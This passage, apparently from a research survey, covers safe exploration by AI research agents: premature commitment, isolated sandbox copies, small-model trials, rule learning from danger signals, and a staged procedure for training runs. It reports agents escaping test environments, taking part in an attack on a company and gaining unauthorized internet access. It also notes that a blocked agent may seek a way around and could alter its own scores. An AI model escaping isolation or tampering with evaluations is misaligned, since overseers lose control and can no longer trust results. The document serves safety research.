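Research agents can also explore too little. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model and additional money for experiments.

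The agents handled all the engineering and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the tool it was supposed to design couldn't exist. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and never restarted from a different idea.

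Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, although this agent used up its budget in just over two days. Two projects are a very small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and stronger models have come out since. But the early commitment is visible in the agents' logs, so that finding doesn't depend on the graders' judgment.

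In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a similar habit in agents trained only to complete tasks, which explored simulated households, science tasks and crafting games narrowly and repetitively. They listed the facts that a competent explorer should discover in each environment, such as where objects are and what they do, and measured the share that an agent found. Rewarding agents for discovery as well as task completion improved both their exploration and their later performance on tasks.

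A minimum number of tests per idea would prevent some premature rejections. Suppose the agent compares k ideas and the scores have normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. If one idea is truly better than the rest by at least Δ, the agent will give it the highest average score with probability at least 1 − δ after

n ≥ (8s²/Δ²) · ln(2k/δ)

tests of each idea. With that many tests, all the averages are probably within Δ/2 of their true values, so no worse idea can overtake the best one. For six ideas, noise of 2 points, a lead of 4 points and δ = 0.05, n is 11. An agent that drops an idea after one disappointing run has far less evidence than this.

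Exploring a wider range of ideas isn't always worthwhile. In their work on alignment faults, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the variety of an agent team's ideas and its progress. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, and scores still improved. Those agents had a clear numerical score, whereas the agents with open research questions had to judge for themselves whether an approach was failing.

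In the runs that became unsafe after ordinary faults, the agents also explored more. An agent can therefore try too many ways around an obstacle while considering too few ideas. A general instruction to be cautious could make it drop ideas even sooner. It makes more sense to restrict the agent's permissions tightly but let it choose hypotheses freely.

### Isolated copies in place of smoothness

If an agent can completely undo an experiment, it can explore safely without assuming that similar experiments have similar results. It can copy its working environment, run a program there and discard the copy if something goes wrong. This relies on the reset assumption, which suits software much better than a chemical reactor.

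Let C be the cost of losing a copy, H the greatest possible harm outside it, and q an upper limit on the chance that a trial has any effect outside, whatever happened in earlier trials. Then

- the expected cost of a trial is at most C + qH;
- the chance of any outside effect in N trials is at most Nq.

Neither statement requires a distance or a Lipschitz constant. If a copy costs $20 and the worst outside harm is $10 million, q must be below 2 in a million for the expected outside harm to cost less than the copy. With q at that level, the chance of any outside effect in 20,000 trials is at most 4%.

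The copy has to include everything the program depends on. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, give the example of a Python program connected to a database. Copying only the database may leave the program using outdated information about it, while copying only the program lets experimental changes leak into the real database. The agent can't copy external services, such as somebody else's website, so the system has to block them or replace them with simulations.

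Computing resources are also a problem. None of the five database systems that Ang and colleagues tested could complete their benchmark for agents that create many branches, which are separate copies of the same starting state. In one search with 1,000 steps, one system completed 3% and another 17%. Their prototype can save the state of a file system in 66 milliseconds, so copying files need not be slow.

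Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its controls, but it paused training again after another agent gained unauthorized internet access on 20 September. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had reached real organizations during tests (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*).

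Wrongly believing that an environment is isolated is much like setting a Lipschitz constant too low. Safe runs can't confirm either assumption, and one failure invalidates every certificate that relied on it. The false belief in isolation may be worse in one respect, because a capable agent that is blocked may look for a way around, so the chance of escape can rise as the agent improves. Copies of the same environment also share any gap in its isolation.

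OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone couldn't contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. EconoTimes reports that by November OpenAI was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involved tools.

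Monitoring can limit how long an escape lasts, but it can't retrieve data that has already left. Isolation also doesn't protect anyone from results that people release on purpose, such as a trained model with a hidden fault.

### Trying a small model first

Training a small model before a large one limits both the consequences of a failure and the capabilities of the resulting model. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards.

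For all ten alignment faults that the agents reduced, their methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had practised on. But when the agents tried to improve performance on only one test, the result didn't generalize, so the variety of tests seems to matter.

A factor of 4.7 is also a fairly small increase. Going from 2 billion to 200 billion parameters is a factor of 100, or about three increases of that size (4.7³ ≈ 104), and success after one doesn't guarantee success after the next. Running the search directly on a larger model avoids this extrapolation but takes more compute. Chen and colleagues ran it on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, and again reduced the faults.

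Results from a small model are most likely to carry over to a larger one when the small model already shows the behaviour and the same tests measure it at both sizes. They are least informative about harms that require an ability the small model lacks. For example, a model that can't write working attack code will stay contained during a test even if its isolation is poor.

This is why small runs can't replace a fresh safety assessment at each stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI hopes to develop these into full safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation. But it acknowledges that matching aviation's rigour is difficult, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

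### Learning limits from sparse warnings

Nobody can list every dangerous action in advance, so an agent might learn some limits from warnings. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested this in five small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares to reach a goal. Some actions earned visible reward but caused hidden harm, such as pushing a box into a corner where nobody could retrieve it.

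The method, EPO-Safe, repeats a simple cycle:

1. A language model plans its moves according to a set of written rules.
2. After each episode, it learns which steps were dangerous, but not why or how dangerous they were.
3. After three episodes, it compares what happened and rewrites the rules.
4. The next round starts with only those rules as its memory.

After three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings was zero in all five worlds. The written rules could be specific, for example that a certain square was dangerous only when entered from the north. People can read and correct such rules more easily than a neural network's weights.

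Zero warnings didn't always mean good performance. In a world where a supervisor was present only half the time, Claude's median safety score was 25, although the best policy scored 41. (The paper's text reports 41, but its table of results gives 25.)

Reflection without warnings could make behaviour worse. In a boat race where going the wrong way was harmful, an agent with fixed instructions had a median safety score of 20. An agent that revised its rules using only the visible reward fell to −10, while EPO-Safe stayed at 20.

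Gallego also added false alarms. When half of all safe steps triggered one, the safety score fell by 15% on average, but by 59% in the world with the absent supervisor. With many false alarms, the agent sometimes adopted a rule to ignore any warning that hadn't appeared in at least two episodes. This is a reasonable way to filter noise, but it means ignoring the first real warning, which is dangerous when the harm is irreversible.

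The tests didn't include missed warnings, which are the more dangerous error, or long delays before a warning arrives. The agent also has to do the dangerous thing at least once to learn from it, so the method is suited to mistakes made inside an isolated copy. There is also no proof that the rules will hold in a new situation.

Learning when to stop may not be enough either, because doing nothing can cause an accident. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes a system that learns from outcomes such as collisions, both to predict trouble and to steer out of it. A research agent that stops halfway through moving a dataset may leave both copies incomplete, so it needs a tested way to finish or reverse the move.

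### A procedure for proposing training runs

An agent that proposes training runs could combine these methods in the following order. The last column lists what can be proved mathematically at each step.

| Step | What happens | What has a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People list the permitted actions, data and services, and separate software blocks everything else | Nothing about harms that people left off the list |
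| 2 | People build an isolated copy, try to break out of it and check that a reset restores everything | The chance of an outside effect is at most Nq, if q is right |
| 3 | The agent repeats a trusted training script on a small model | Nothing; past runs are only evidence |
| 4 | The agent tunes numbers in that script, using pessimistic bounds on memory and cost | Every trial is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, if the seed, smoothness and noise assumptions hold |
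| 5 | The agent tests each code change in a fresh copy, with a fixed computing budget, and stops at outside faults it can't fix with its existing permissions | The budget holds if separate software enforces it; nothing about the agent's other behaviour |
| 6 | The agent tests each idea n times before dropping any | It probably finds the best idea on its list, if the noise and the lead are as assumed |
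| 7 | A separate evaluator tests the trained model on hidden cases and counts every attempt | An upper limit on the failure rate for cases drawn in the same way |
| 8 | People approve a model a few times larger, and the evaluator repeats its tests | Nothing about the larger model until the tests are complete |
| 9 | People decide whether code, models or messages may leave the copy | Results about mentors apply only if their conditions hold |

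Step 7 can give too much reassurance. If a model gives no harmful answers in 1,000 independent test cases, its failure rate on such cases is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the evaluator tests 20 models and wants 95% confidence for all of them together, the limit for a model with no harmful answers rises to about 0.6%. At that rate, a model could give up to 6,000 harmful answers in a million uses, even if users ask the same kinds of questions as the test.

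If anyone finds a gap in the isolation, people should stop every copy with the same gap and recheck results from earlier runs. An agent that could reach outside its copy may have been able to access the hidden test cases or change its own scores.
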